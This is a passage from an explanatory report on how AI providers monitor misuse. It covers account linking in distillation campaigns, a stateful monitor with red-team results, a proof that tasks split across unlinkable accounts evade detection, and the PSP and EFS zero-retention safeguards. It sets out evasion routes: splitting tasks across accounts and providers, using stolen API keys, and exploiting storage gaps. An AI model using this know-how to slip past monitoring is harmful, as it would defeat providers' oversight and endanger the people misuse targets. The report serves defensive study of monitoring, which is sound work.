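Account linking means finding evidence that several accounts belong to one actor. Its clearest successes involve a different kind of misuse, unauthorized distillation. Distillation is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic does not allow competitors to do it with Claude, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

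In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The attributions are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with all three.

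As with the spam network, the individual requests in the distillation campaigns looked innocent, and the misuse showed in the pattern across accounts. In one example, the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as thousands of legitimate customers might. According to Anthropic, the campaigns were recognizable because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

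Similar text showed that the accounts were coordinated, and other records helped identify who was behind them. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic used request metadata to trace these accounts to particular researchers. For all three campaigns, Anthropic also compared network addresses and technical infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used several types of account.

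The largest campaign came later, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The operators' software added the same instruction to every request, which made the traffic extremely repetitive and gave monitors a clear pattern to look for.

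Linking the accounts did not end the campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the services that resell access to Claude work for several clients at once. Two accounts that use the same reseller may therefore belong to different actors.

Linking also works on a much smaller scale. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Here too, the output was highly regular. The person's program asked each time for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions.

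These cases show that activity spread over thousands of accounts can still be detected. They are much weaker evidence that split tasks can be detected when their parts differ. Payment details and network addresses could also connect the accounts behind those tasks, but investigators first need a reason to compare those particular accounts out of millions. In the distillation cases, repetition gave them that reason.

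### A monitor that remembers earlier requests

In a May 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues tried to detect split tasks from the content of the requests. They built a stateful monitor, which stores earlier requests and evaluates new ones together with them. It runs while people are using the model, so it can block a request before the attack is complete.

When a request arrives, a standard monitor first rates how suspicious it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then turns the conversation so far into an embedding, as Clio does with its summaries, and compares it with the centres of the clusters it already has. If *e* is the new embedding and $c_j$ the centre of cluster *j*, it looks for the best match:

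$$j^{*} = \arg\max_{j} \langle e, c_j \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for a standard measure of how similar two embeddings are. If the best match falls below a set level, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the best-matching cluster and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. This takes much less computation than rerunning Clio's kind of clustering for every request. With a million earlier conversations and 5,000 clusters, for instance, the system would compare the new request with 5,000 centres instead of a million conversations.

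Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. Most requests go no further. The system calls on a second language model only if the new request looks quite suspicious by itself, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other accounts. To measure that evidence, it adds up the *k* highest scores in the cluster and checks whether the sum passes a threshold θ:

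$$s_{(1)} + s_{(2)} + \dots + s_{(k)} > \theta$$

If *k* is 5 and θ is 1.8, five requests that each score 0.4 would add up to 2.0 and trigger a review, although a score of 0.4 alone would never justify a refusal. The second model then reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. Because reviews are rare, about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than they would with a standard monitor.

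Because clustering separates unlike requests, the design relies on the parts of a task being at least somewhat alike. Brown and colleagues argue that the parts of a cyberattack share subtle features because they serve a common goal, and that embeddings can capture these features. The monitor also stores the suspicion scores, so a few suspicious requests can draw attention to a cluster even if most of it is ordinary. In the party example, the method would work only if the recipe, the email and the playlist were all slightly festive.

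The team tested the monitor on 50 simulated attacks hidden in harmless records of coding agents and web chats. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
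| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor could also reach a recall of 85.0%, but it then refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor needed a false positive rate of 9.01% to match that recall. The stateful monitor also caught attacks earlier. On a measure that reflects the slowest detections, it let about 25 harmful steps through before intervening, which may still be enough to do damage. A standard monitor that caught fewer attacks let about 37 through.

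Real traffic is far more diluted than either test. One of the simulated mixtures contained 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 attack conversations, a ratio of 100 to 1. If the same attack took place among 10 million conversations, the ratio would be about 37,000 to 1. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor keeps its advantage as harmless traffic grows, but that the advantage narrows. The recall figures in the table do not show this narrowing clearly, since the lead is 6 to 12 percentage points in the first mixture and about 11 in the second, at different false positive rates. They do show that the stateful monitor can outperform a standard monitor and still miss a third of the attacks.

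The difficulty probably arises because harmless requests sometimes receive middling scores too. If 1% of the harmless requests on some topic score 0.4 or more, a cluster of 100 will contain about one of them, too few to trigger a review in the example above. A cluster of 10,000 will contain about 100, so its five highest scores will always pass the threshold. The provider then has to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through, or run many more reviews. During development, the team did find that ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, so they removed duplicates and showed the second model only the most suspicious entries.

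False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, a provider would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, to judge requests. A newer model might do better, but it would also improve the standard monitor.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found weaknesses, and the team repaired some of them, but Brown and colleagues say a determined attacker can still hide evidence. The monitor was also unexpectedly good at catching ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people making them tend to reuse variations of the same text, even when they change accounts.

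### Two situations with the same logs

A better monitor would presumably catch more split tasks, but some can't be identified from a provider's logs. Suppose three accounts each ask a model for a piece of ordinary code. The accounts might belong to three strangers who each use their own piece, or to one person who combines the pieces into something harmful on a private computer. If the requests, their timing and the account details are the same in both cases, the logs are the same too, and nobody can tell from them which case occurred.

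The consequence for detection is easy to calculate. Let *L* be the logs, and consider any rule that decides from *L* whether to raise an alarm. Since *L* is the same in both situations,

$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{one attacker}] = \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{three strangers}]$$

For cases of this kind, recall equals the false positive rate. A rule that wrongly flags 1% of such groups of strangers will catch 1% of such attackers, which is no better than picking groups at random. Differential privacy imposes the same limit when ε and δ are both zero, but it does so through noise the provider adds to hide individuals. In these cases, the logs never contained the information needed to tell attackers from strangers.

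*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) proves a general version of the argument. The proof covers any monitor that works from the record of requests, however much memory or computing power it has. Embeddings, summaries and suspicion scores do not help with this question, because the provider calculates them all from the same record. The model's answers do not help either, because they would be the same in both situations.

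The provider can still stop the attacker by refusing requests, but legitimate users pay for it. Suppose a harmful task needs several parts and, for every attack, *c* other people ask for the least popular part for innocent reasons. The provider cannot tell these people from the attacker. If it refuses that part to everyone, the attack fails and *c* innocent people receive a refusal. If it refuses everyone only half the time, half the attacks fail at an average cost of *c*/2 refusals. When the provider accepts an average of *B* innocent refusals per attack, the lowest success rate it can force on the attacker is

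$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{c}\right)$$

With *c* = 20, stopping half the attacks means refusing an average of ten legitimate requests for each one. Sun and colleagues derive this for an attacker who makes a single attempt, and the trade-off is worse for the provider if the attacker can retry after a refusal.

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked more legitimate use than the researchers allowed (1% of harmless requests for the same capabilities and 0.5% of unrelated traffic). One policy was adapted from a monitor by Brown and colleagues, who had reported considerably better results in their own earlier test. The two findings are compatible because the earlier test accepted higher false positive rates and its harmless traffic did not consist of requests for exactly what the attacker wanted.

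How much the theoretical limit matters depends on how often the two situations really produce identical logs, and nobody has measured that. Sun and colleagues point out that public data do not show who combines answers outside the service, and their own test used artificial traffic. The operators in Anthropic's distillation cases left many other traces, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and GTG-1002 sent requests faster than a human could. The proof does not apply once the logs contain a trace of this kind, because the two situations no longer look the same.

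The history of an account can be such a trace. If legitimate users of a capability mostly have old, recognisable accounts and attackers mostly have new ones, a provider can be stricter with new accounts. In the simplest setting that Sun and colleagues analyse, this stops nearly every attack with very little effect on established users. This approach fails if many legitimate users are also new, as is normal for a growing service, and the provider would then be refusing people who have just signed up.

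### Identity checks

Providers could require every customer to prove their identity, since the missing information is who is behind each account. A provider could then group all of one person's accounts and investigate them as a single account, so a task split across ten accounts would be no harder to detect than one split across ten sessions within one account.

Anthropic reports that it can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from a country it does not serve, and that it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Selective checks spare most customers the inconvenience, but checks triggered by signs of abuse can miss a split task, because its parts may never produce such signs.

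Checks also raise the price of each new account, which hurts large operations most. If a convincing false identity cost \$50, the 24,000 accounts in the first distillation case would cost \$1.2 million, while ten accounts for a split task would cost \$500.

Someone other than the verified person may also be using an account. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to reach the model, so the activity appeared under the customers' names. A separate criminal group got fraudulent accounts past identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. Identity checks also cannot reveal that two properly verified people are working together.

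Sun and colleagues note that stronger identification somewhat reduces users' access and privacy, but do not estimate by how much. Some people have no accepted documents, and others, such as journalists or dissidents, have good reasons not to link their names to their questions. The provider would also hold identity records that thieves could steal. These drawbacks are easier to justify if identification is required for a few dangerous capabilities rather than for a whole service. For advanced biology, Anthropic favours trusted access programmes, which consider a user's account and institution. An independent researcher with a legitimate project might find it hard to qualify.

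### Several providers, none of which sees the whole

Even if a provider identifies every customer correctly, it doesn't learn what they do at other providers. If someone takes each part of a task to a different provider, each provider's logs contain one ordinary request from an ordinary customer, and a stateful monitor has no other part of the task to connect it to.

Anthropic found that a studio in China had divided work this way to run a network of dating apps. The studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps and run over 4,700 invented personalities, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. It told users they were talking to real people. A second company's model suggested replies for the human workers who appeared alongside the invented personalities, and an image model produced profile pictures. In any single conversation with Claude, the instructions looked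 like those for an ordinary role-play service, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible.

Anthropic still uncovered the operation and passed details to the other providers. Claude's share of the work was about 2.36 million messages, so Anthropic saw far more than a small fragment. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether providers would detect a task in which each of them handles only a few requests.

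One provider's traffic sometimes contains evidence of activity at another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, collected answers to cybersecurity problems from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic could see part of a campaign that mainly targeted a competitor, but only because the operators happened to bring the other model's answers to Claude.

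### Sharing information between providers

Providers already share some information about misuse. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These indicators can include network addresses or web domains that an operation uses. More than one company has encountered the same actors. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also harvested answers from OpenAI's models.

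In a case from Kenya, OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious activity by a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then searched its own traffic and found an account that produced political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous comments from the public. The tip gave investigators a starting point, as the volume of requests had in the GTG-1002 case.

But a company can send a tip only after it notices something. If each part of a split task looks harmless to the provider that receives it, no provider has a reason to send one. To find such a task without a tip, providers would have to compare ordinary traffic routinely, including that of people under no suspicion. Each company would be giving competitors information about its customers, many of whom discuss confidential business in their conversations. A shared database would also attract hackers and make it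 easier for governments to obtain customers' information.

Companies could expose less user data by sharing only account details, such as coded versions of payment records or phone numbers, and not conversations. Matching these details might show that one person has accounts at three companies, but so do many ordinary users. Somebody would still have to read the conversations from all three accounts together to learn whether the accounts serve a common purpose.

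Sharing warnings between providers can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly identifies an account as part of an operation and others act on the warning, an innocent customer could lose access to several services at once and struggle to find out why. Providers can reduce this risk by treating a tip as a reason to investigate rather than to ban, as Anthropic did in the Kenyan case. However, a provider can investigate past activity only if it still has the conversations.

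## Business and API traffic that the provider does not store

Whether a provider still has a conversation depends mostly on how the customer reached the model. The provider keeps a record when a person chats on its website, but keeps almost nothing when a bank's software sends requests under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. If the bank rents the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, then Amazon, rather than the model's developer, may hold any record that exists.

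In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that they could not safely monitor their most capable models by judging each request on its own. They disagreed publicly about who should store the request history, but both then built systems that keep it with the customer.

### What each arrangement leaves to analyse

Providers have the most data to examine from consumer accounts. Anthropic already stores the prompts and responses of Free, Pro and Max users, as its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention (ZDR) to ordinary ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

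Businesses mostly use the API. By default, OpenAI logs their prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs the data to prevent harm. Anthropic keeps API traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, and by default none of its staff can read it. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter.

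| Arrangement | Stored data | For how long | Who may read it | Analysis that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Prompts and responses | Depends on the consumer terms | Authorised safety staff | Classifiers, clustering and account investigations |
| Standard API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Usually 30 days | Approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | The same, within the 30 days |
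| ZDR | Classifier results at Anthropic; no prompts or responses, apart from stated exceptions | Content disappears after processing | Nobody at the provider, apart from the exceptions | Checks on each request, and counts of what they flagged |
| Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Prompts and responses, inside the cloud company's systems | 30 days | At Amazon, its own safety reviewers | Analysis by the cloud company, separate from Anthropic's other traffic |

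Amazon's cloud offers Claude in two forms. Anthropic handles the stored data for Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon keeps the data for Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers. According to HKU SPACE's copy of Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, Amazon keeps prompts and outputs for human safety review within its own systems, and using the model does not require sharing them with Anthropic.

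Someone who uses Claude through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud has a usage history in three places. Linking these histories may be nearly as hard as linking activity across three different developers, even though every request went to the same model.

A provider may also store only part of a company's traffic. Anthropic sets data retention separately for each workspace, and OpenAI's customers can choose it for each project, so the logs may include one team's requests but not another's.

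### What a provider can still detect under ZDR

Under zero data retention (ZDR), classifiers still check each request and can stop an answer. Anthropic also keeps the classifier results, and its agreements allow it to store prompts and responses where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI has a narrower exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report.

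A provider that keeps only classifier results can still do limited aggregate analysis. Suppose a malware classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. An account that sends 10,000 harmless requests a month should have about 10 flags, and chance would rarely produce more than 20. An account with 40 flags on the same volume would stand out, even though nobody could read its requests. The provider could ask the customer for an explanation, but it could not check for itself whether the flags came from a criminal or from a security firm's legitimate work.

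Clio groups conversations by meaning by summarising each one and then clustering the summaries, so it can't work once the text is gone. A provider could create an embedding while it processes a request and store only that. But an embedding is a record of what the customer wrote about, so keeping it would undermine the no-storage promise that customers asked for.

The parts of a split task are the requests most likely to leave no record, because each one looks harmless and may not be flagged. A provider that can only check requests one at a time is using roughly the standard monitor that Brown and colleagues tested, which missed most of the simulated attacks split across accounts.

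ZDR also stops a provider from reviewing past conversations. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic could follow up OpenAI's tip because it still had the conversations. If the offender's account had been under ZDR, Anthropic would have had little to search except classifier results. A provider that improves a classifier also cannot run it on last month's ZDR traffic to learn what the old version missed.

The research results in the 2024 Clio paper omit business customers, and Clio's safety runs left out certain trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Readers therefore cannot infer how common a type of corporate misuse is from its absence in the published results.

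It is hard to estimate how much misuse this hides. The companies' announcements about ZDR do not give the share of traffic it covers. The customers who want it are often very large, but the provider has approved them, and misuse is probably rarer among them than among anonymous accounts. However, the provider approves the organisation, not every employee or outsider who might use its access.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

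Anthropic changed its data retention rules on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for biology and cybersecurity. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic required 30 days of retention for both on every platform, overriding earlier zero-retention agreements.

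The rule applies to "covered models", which Anthropic considers a substantial step up in capability and in risk if misused. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six, three versions each of Fable and Mythos. Customers could keep ZDR on other models. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reported that Anthropic did not impose the requirement on the latest version of Opus, another of its model lines.

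Anthropic justifies storage by pointing to attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as espionage, data extortion, and repeatedly rewording a forbidden request in the hope that one version will work. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that customers would dislike the storage rule and that it could damage the business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential.

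A company that expects to lose money through a safety rule probably believes the rule is useful. A count of attacks that only stored data had revealed would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic's public explanations of the rule do not include one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company also gave no specific reason for choosing 30 days.

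According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers generally accepted the security argument, but many could not use the models on those terms. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Regulated companies also have rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review any alerts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that European companies also had difficulty approving such storage under the EU's data protection law.

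On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), which analyses related requests together without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. OpenAI argued that software could find such patterns while the customer kept control of the content, so businesses would not have to choose between the best models and their privacy obligations.

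The Wall Street Journal saw the proposal as an attempt to win over Anthropic's dissatisfied customers, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including many of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR for their internal business applications. Amazon's version of this offer runs until 31 December 2026.

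The temporary offer reopened part of the gap that Anthropic had tried to close in June. Limiting the offer to internal use reduces the risk because the public cannot reach the model through these accounts, but it does not protect against a dishonest employee or a thief with an employee's credentials. Anthropic can withdraw the offer if it finds misuse, but it has less history to search during this period.

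### Two systems that store the history with the customer

Both systems are now available to some customers. PSP began reaching API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's API documentation does not give that date, but it now lists ZDR with PSP as an option and refers readers to the technical white paper OpenAI had promised for September. It still lists ZDR without PSP.

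An early version of EFS followed on 23 November, Bloomberg reporter Rachel Metz wrote in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes it as a public beta. It works with Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry service is still to come.

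| | PSP with ZDR | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | In storage the customer controls | In the customer's own cloud storage, if the customer chooses this |
| Which content goes into storage | Requests that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects, with their responses | Prompts and responses from Mythos and Fable models |
| How long it stays there | 30 days | 30 days |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer can hold keys without which OpenAI cannot decrypt the content | The customer |
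| What the automated system reads | Related requests and responses | A rolling window of traffic, in occasional 15-minute scans |
| Who receives the alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets a category and a severity level | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without access to the content |
| Who can investigate | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares material | The customer |

In both systems, "zero retention" refers only to what the provider keeps. The conversations may still exist for 30 days, during which an automated system can read them.

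The two systems may differ in how much they store. Metz reports that EFS customers must keep prompts and responses for 30 days. According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, PSP stores only interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects. OpenAI's documentation partly supports this. It states that for one of OpenAI's API services, under a related arrangement, flagged content and a sample of requests may be stored for automated review.

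This matters most for a split task. Suppose the classifier refers none of its ten parts and the sampling rule selects 10% of requests, an invented figure. The chance that PSP stores at least two parts is then

$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.26$$

A system that stored everything would have all ten. PSP could do much better if its classifier also refers requests that look only slightly suspicious, which is the kind of evidence that the stateful monitor by Brown and colleagues adds up. But detecting a task whose parts look entirely ordinary would still depend on the sampling rate.

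If every request is stored for 30 days and someone works steadily on a harmful project for three months, only about a third of the project's requests are in storage at any one time. An early alert helps because the customer can copy the relevant records before they expire.

The customer also needs people who can review the alerts. EFS delivers each one as a "Safety Case", a file without prompts or responses, which security teams can load into the software they already use to track threats. Anthropic says human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under EFS the reviewer works for the customer and may know things that Anthropic does not, such as whether the company had authorised a simulated attack on its own network. A bank with a large security department can probably review alerts well, while a smaller company may struggle to judge one about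 biological weapons.

The provider's staff cannot read flagged conversations to check whether an alert was right, and Anthropic does not use the data to train its classifiers. Unless customers report back, the system could keep making the same mistakes unnoticed. Neither company's announcement gives a recall or a false positive rate for its system, so outsiders cannot compare the systems with ordinary monitoring.

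Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that PSP was technically feasible and that the hard part was verifying it. Speaking before Anthropic announced EFS, he said the dispute was about where the evidence should be held. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and the customer to hold the case. EFS has since moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

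Some technical tools can help with verification. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer's cloud records every operation Anthropic performs with the customer's key. Customers can therefore see that software used their key, although the record alone would not show what the software concluded. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali discusses remote attestation, a technique for proving to an outsider which program a server is running. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

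According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing a stricter approach called private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them. Safety checks would presumably have to run in the same protected environment as the model, because no other system at OpenAI could read the text.

### Patterns across different customers

Anthropic found the spam network, and later the distillation campaigns, because many accounts sent similar requests. It is unclear whether EFS or PSP could find such a pattern if the accounts belonged to different customers. Anthropic writes about connecting activity "across time and accounts", and OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the dangers it wants to detect. However, both could mean accounts belonging to a single customer, since a large company may have thousands, and neither announcement says that the system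 compares one customer's content with another's.

These designs make it difficult to compare conversations across customers. Each customer's conversations are stored separately, possibly encrypted with a separate key. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the EFS safeguards, and the whole data flow stays within its systems. Software could in principle read from several customers' stores and compare the results, but the customers would have to allow it, and many of them asked for these systems to keep their data apart.

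The provider can still compare the alerts. If five customers receive alerts about malware in the same week, the cause could be a coordinated campaign, or all five could have started using the same security tool. Anthropic could settle this question for the spam network by examining the accounts, but an alert with only a category and a severity level does not show whether two customers' requests were similar.

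This gap is probably more serious when people misuse an approved customer's access, for example as users of a popular product built on the model, than when an operator runs fake accounts. Anthropic allows certain products to extend ZDR on its covered models to their own eligible business customers, so the person typing the request may be two contracts away from the provider. An operator with hundreds of fake accounts would have trouble getting ZDR approval for each one, so those accounts would mostly stay in standard traffic, where the provider can still compare the text.

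### When the customer is the abuser

Sending alerts to the customer works if the customer wants to stop the misuse. If a bank employee tries to write malware, the bank has good reason to investigate and can identify the employee faster than the provider could. But if the customer's management is behind the misuse, the managers learn from the alert that they have been detected, and nobody independent of them can read the conversations.

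Both companies therefore receive alerts themselves. OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's first description of EFS mentioned only signals to the customer, but Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert. It is less certain that this works the same way on Bedrock and Google Cloud, where the cloud company runs the safeguards.

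A provider that receives such a warning has little evidence to act on. It can close the account and risk cutting off an innocent business, or it can ask the customer for the conversations, which a guilty customer can refuse to share. A refusal might add to the suspicion, since an honest customer can share the conversations as part of an appeal. But it would be weak evidence, because some honest customers, such as law firms, may be legally unable to hand over their clients' documents.

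OpenAI's documentation also describes two ways to change a customer's terms. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the customer's content encrypted on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. "Safety Retention" applies when OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it allows staff to read content that classifiers have flagged as a possible violation. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before either change, so a customer who was misusing the service would know that the company was watching more closely. Neither change can recover conversations that OpenAI never stored.

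Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw its temporary zero data retention (ZDR) offer for covered models in response to misuse, and its ordinary ZDR agreements contain an exception for combating harm. In either case, the provider gains access to evidence only after a classifier, an automated scan, unusual account activity or an outside tip has raised its suspicion.

When customers control the storage, monitoring also depends on what they keep there. Convective says OpenAI requires customers to keep PSP records for the full 30 days and holds an index of them. OpenAI could presumably use the index to notice that a record was missing, but it could no longer learn what the record contained.

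### Stolen credentials

An innocent customer can also look like an abuser if someone steals its API key, as happened to the companies whose keys the hacktivist in Anthropic's report used. Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security explains that each request made with a stolen key can look ordinary, and that the theft can be detected only by comparing the activity with the customer's normal use.

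Providers can detect some changes in a customer's usage without storing conversations. Zero data retention (ZDR) covers prompts and responses, but providers also hold account and usage data, such as how many requests a customer sends. If an insurance company's traffic suddenly grew tenfold, the provider could see this from the request count and warn the company.

Smaller thefts are harder to see this way. Suppose the insurer sends 100,000 requests a day and the number normally varies by about 5,000. A thief who adds 500 would not noticeably change the total. The content would reveal much more if the insurer's requests were about claims and the thief's were about breaking into a hospital network. In clusters of about 100 conversations each, the thief's 500 would fill about five clusters on a subject the insurer had never asked about. Aggregate analysis is well suited to this comparison, but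 it requires text that the provider does not keep under ZDR.

Classifier results could provide some of the missing information. If the classifiers normally flag none of the insurer's requests as related to cyberattacks and suddenly flag 50 a day, Anthropic would have good reason to contact the company even under ZDR. If a thief's requests produced no flags, Anthropic would see only the small change in volume.

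The victim may have no record of the thief's requests either. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, ZDR on Azure does not affect a customer's own application logs. These logs help when an employee misuses the company's software. But a thief can bypass that software and send requests directly to the provider, so the company's logs would not contain them. If the provider deletes its copy, only the thief has the text.

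EFS should improve on this, because the stored record includes traffic from the provider's side, not just traffic that passed through the customer's software. Its automated systems look specifically for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The customer is also the right recipient for these alerts, since it can recognise that the requests are not its own and cancel the key.

Cancelling the key protects that customer, but the thief may have keys from other companies. Each victim would then hold only part of the thief's activity, recorded as that company's own traffic. The provider could still look for a link in network addresses or other account data, as Anthropic did in the distillation cases. Recognising the thief from the content would require comparing conversations from several victims, and only the victims can permit that.

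## Open-weight models run on private machines

Under ZDR, a provider deletes conversations but still checks each request as it arrives. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no provider is involved. The user downloads the parameters the developer has published, loads them into a free program such as Ollama and types a prompt. The user's own computer then generates the answer without needing an internet connection, so neither the prompt nor the answer has to leave the machine.

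Aggregate usage monitoring misses all misuse of models run on private machines, because the provider never receives those conversations. A larger sample makes a lone actor easier to find on a hosted service, but it does not help detect local misuse.

Other safeguards fail for the same reason. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. Before publishing a model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the parameters can often undo this training easily. Developers also cannot withdraw a model once others have copies, and the old version keeps working even if they publish a safer one.

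### Local copies and hosted copies

The term "open-weight" describes how a developer releases a model, not where the model runs. Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers. That company can log and analyse usage like any other provider, even if it didn't help develop the model.

| Where the model runs | Who can keep the prompts | What monitoring is possible |
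|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Classifiers, clustering and account investigations |
| Another company's service | The hosting company | The same, but by the host |
| A rented server | The user | The cloud company has account, payment and hardware records, but normally no text |
| The user's own machine | The user | None |

Some private machines are probably more exposed than their owners intended. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan by two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys. They found 175,000 computers in 130 countries running Ollama and accepting connections from the public internet. About 23,000 of these were persistently online and produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the 175,000 let the model run code or operate other systems.

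The scan is evidence that people run models themselves on a large scale, outside any provider's monitoring. It could detect that a model was running but not what anyone asked it, so it does not measure misuse. It also missed every machine that does not accept outside connections, which includes most home computers.

### Indirect traces

Without logs, investigators have to infer local misuse from other evidence, such as download counts. These counts are easy to obtain but are weak evidence of misuse. They don't measure the number of users, because one download can supply a whole company and an automated system may fetch the same model every time a server restarts. A high count for a version without refusal training would show demand for such versions, but some of that demand may come from researchers and novelists.

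Statistics from hosting companies cover only what people ask on hosted services. People who choose open-weight models to avoid monitoring are the least likely to appear in them.

Criminal forums are another source of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, follows adverts for AI tools on English- and Russian-language forums. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that this market matured in 2025 and that almost every notable tool promised help with phishing. The adverts show what sellers think criminals will buy, but they are unreliable about the technology. The sellers of Xanthorox claimed to have an independent model, but Google found that the service relied on commercial APIs. Anyone who believed the advert would have counted Xanthorox as misuse beyond the reach of monitoring, although commercial providers were receiving its traffic.

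Malware samples are better evidence, because a program that calls a model usually has to contain the model's name, the address it sends requests to and at least part of its prompts. Analysts who obtain a copy can read all of these. But a sample does not show how many people used the program, and it may not show who wrote it or why.

### Documented cases

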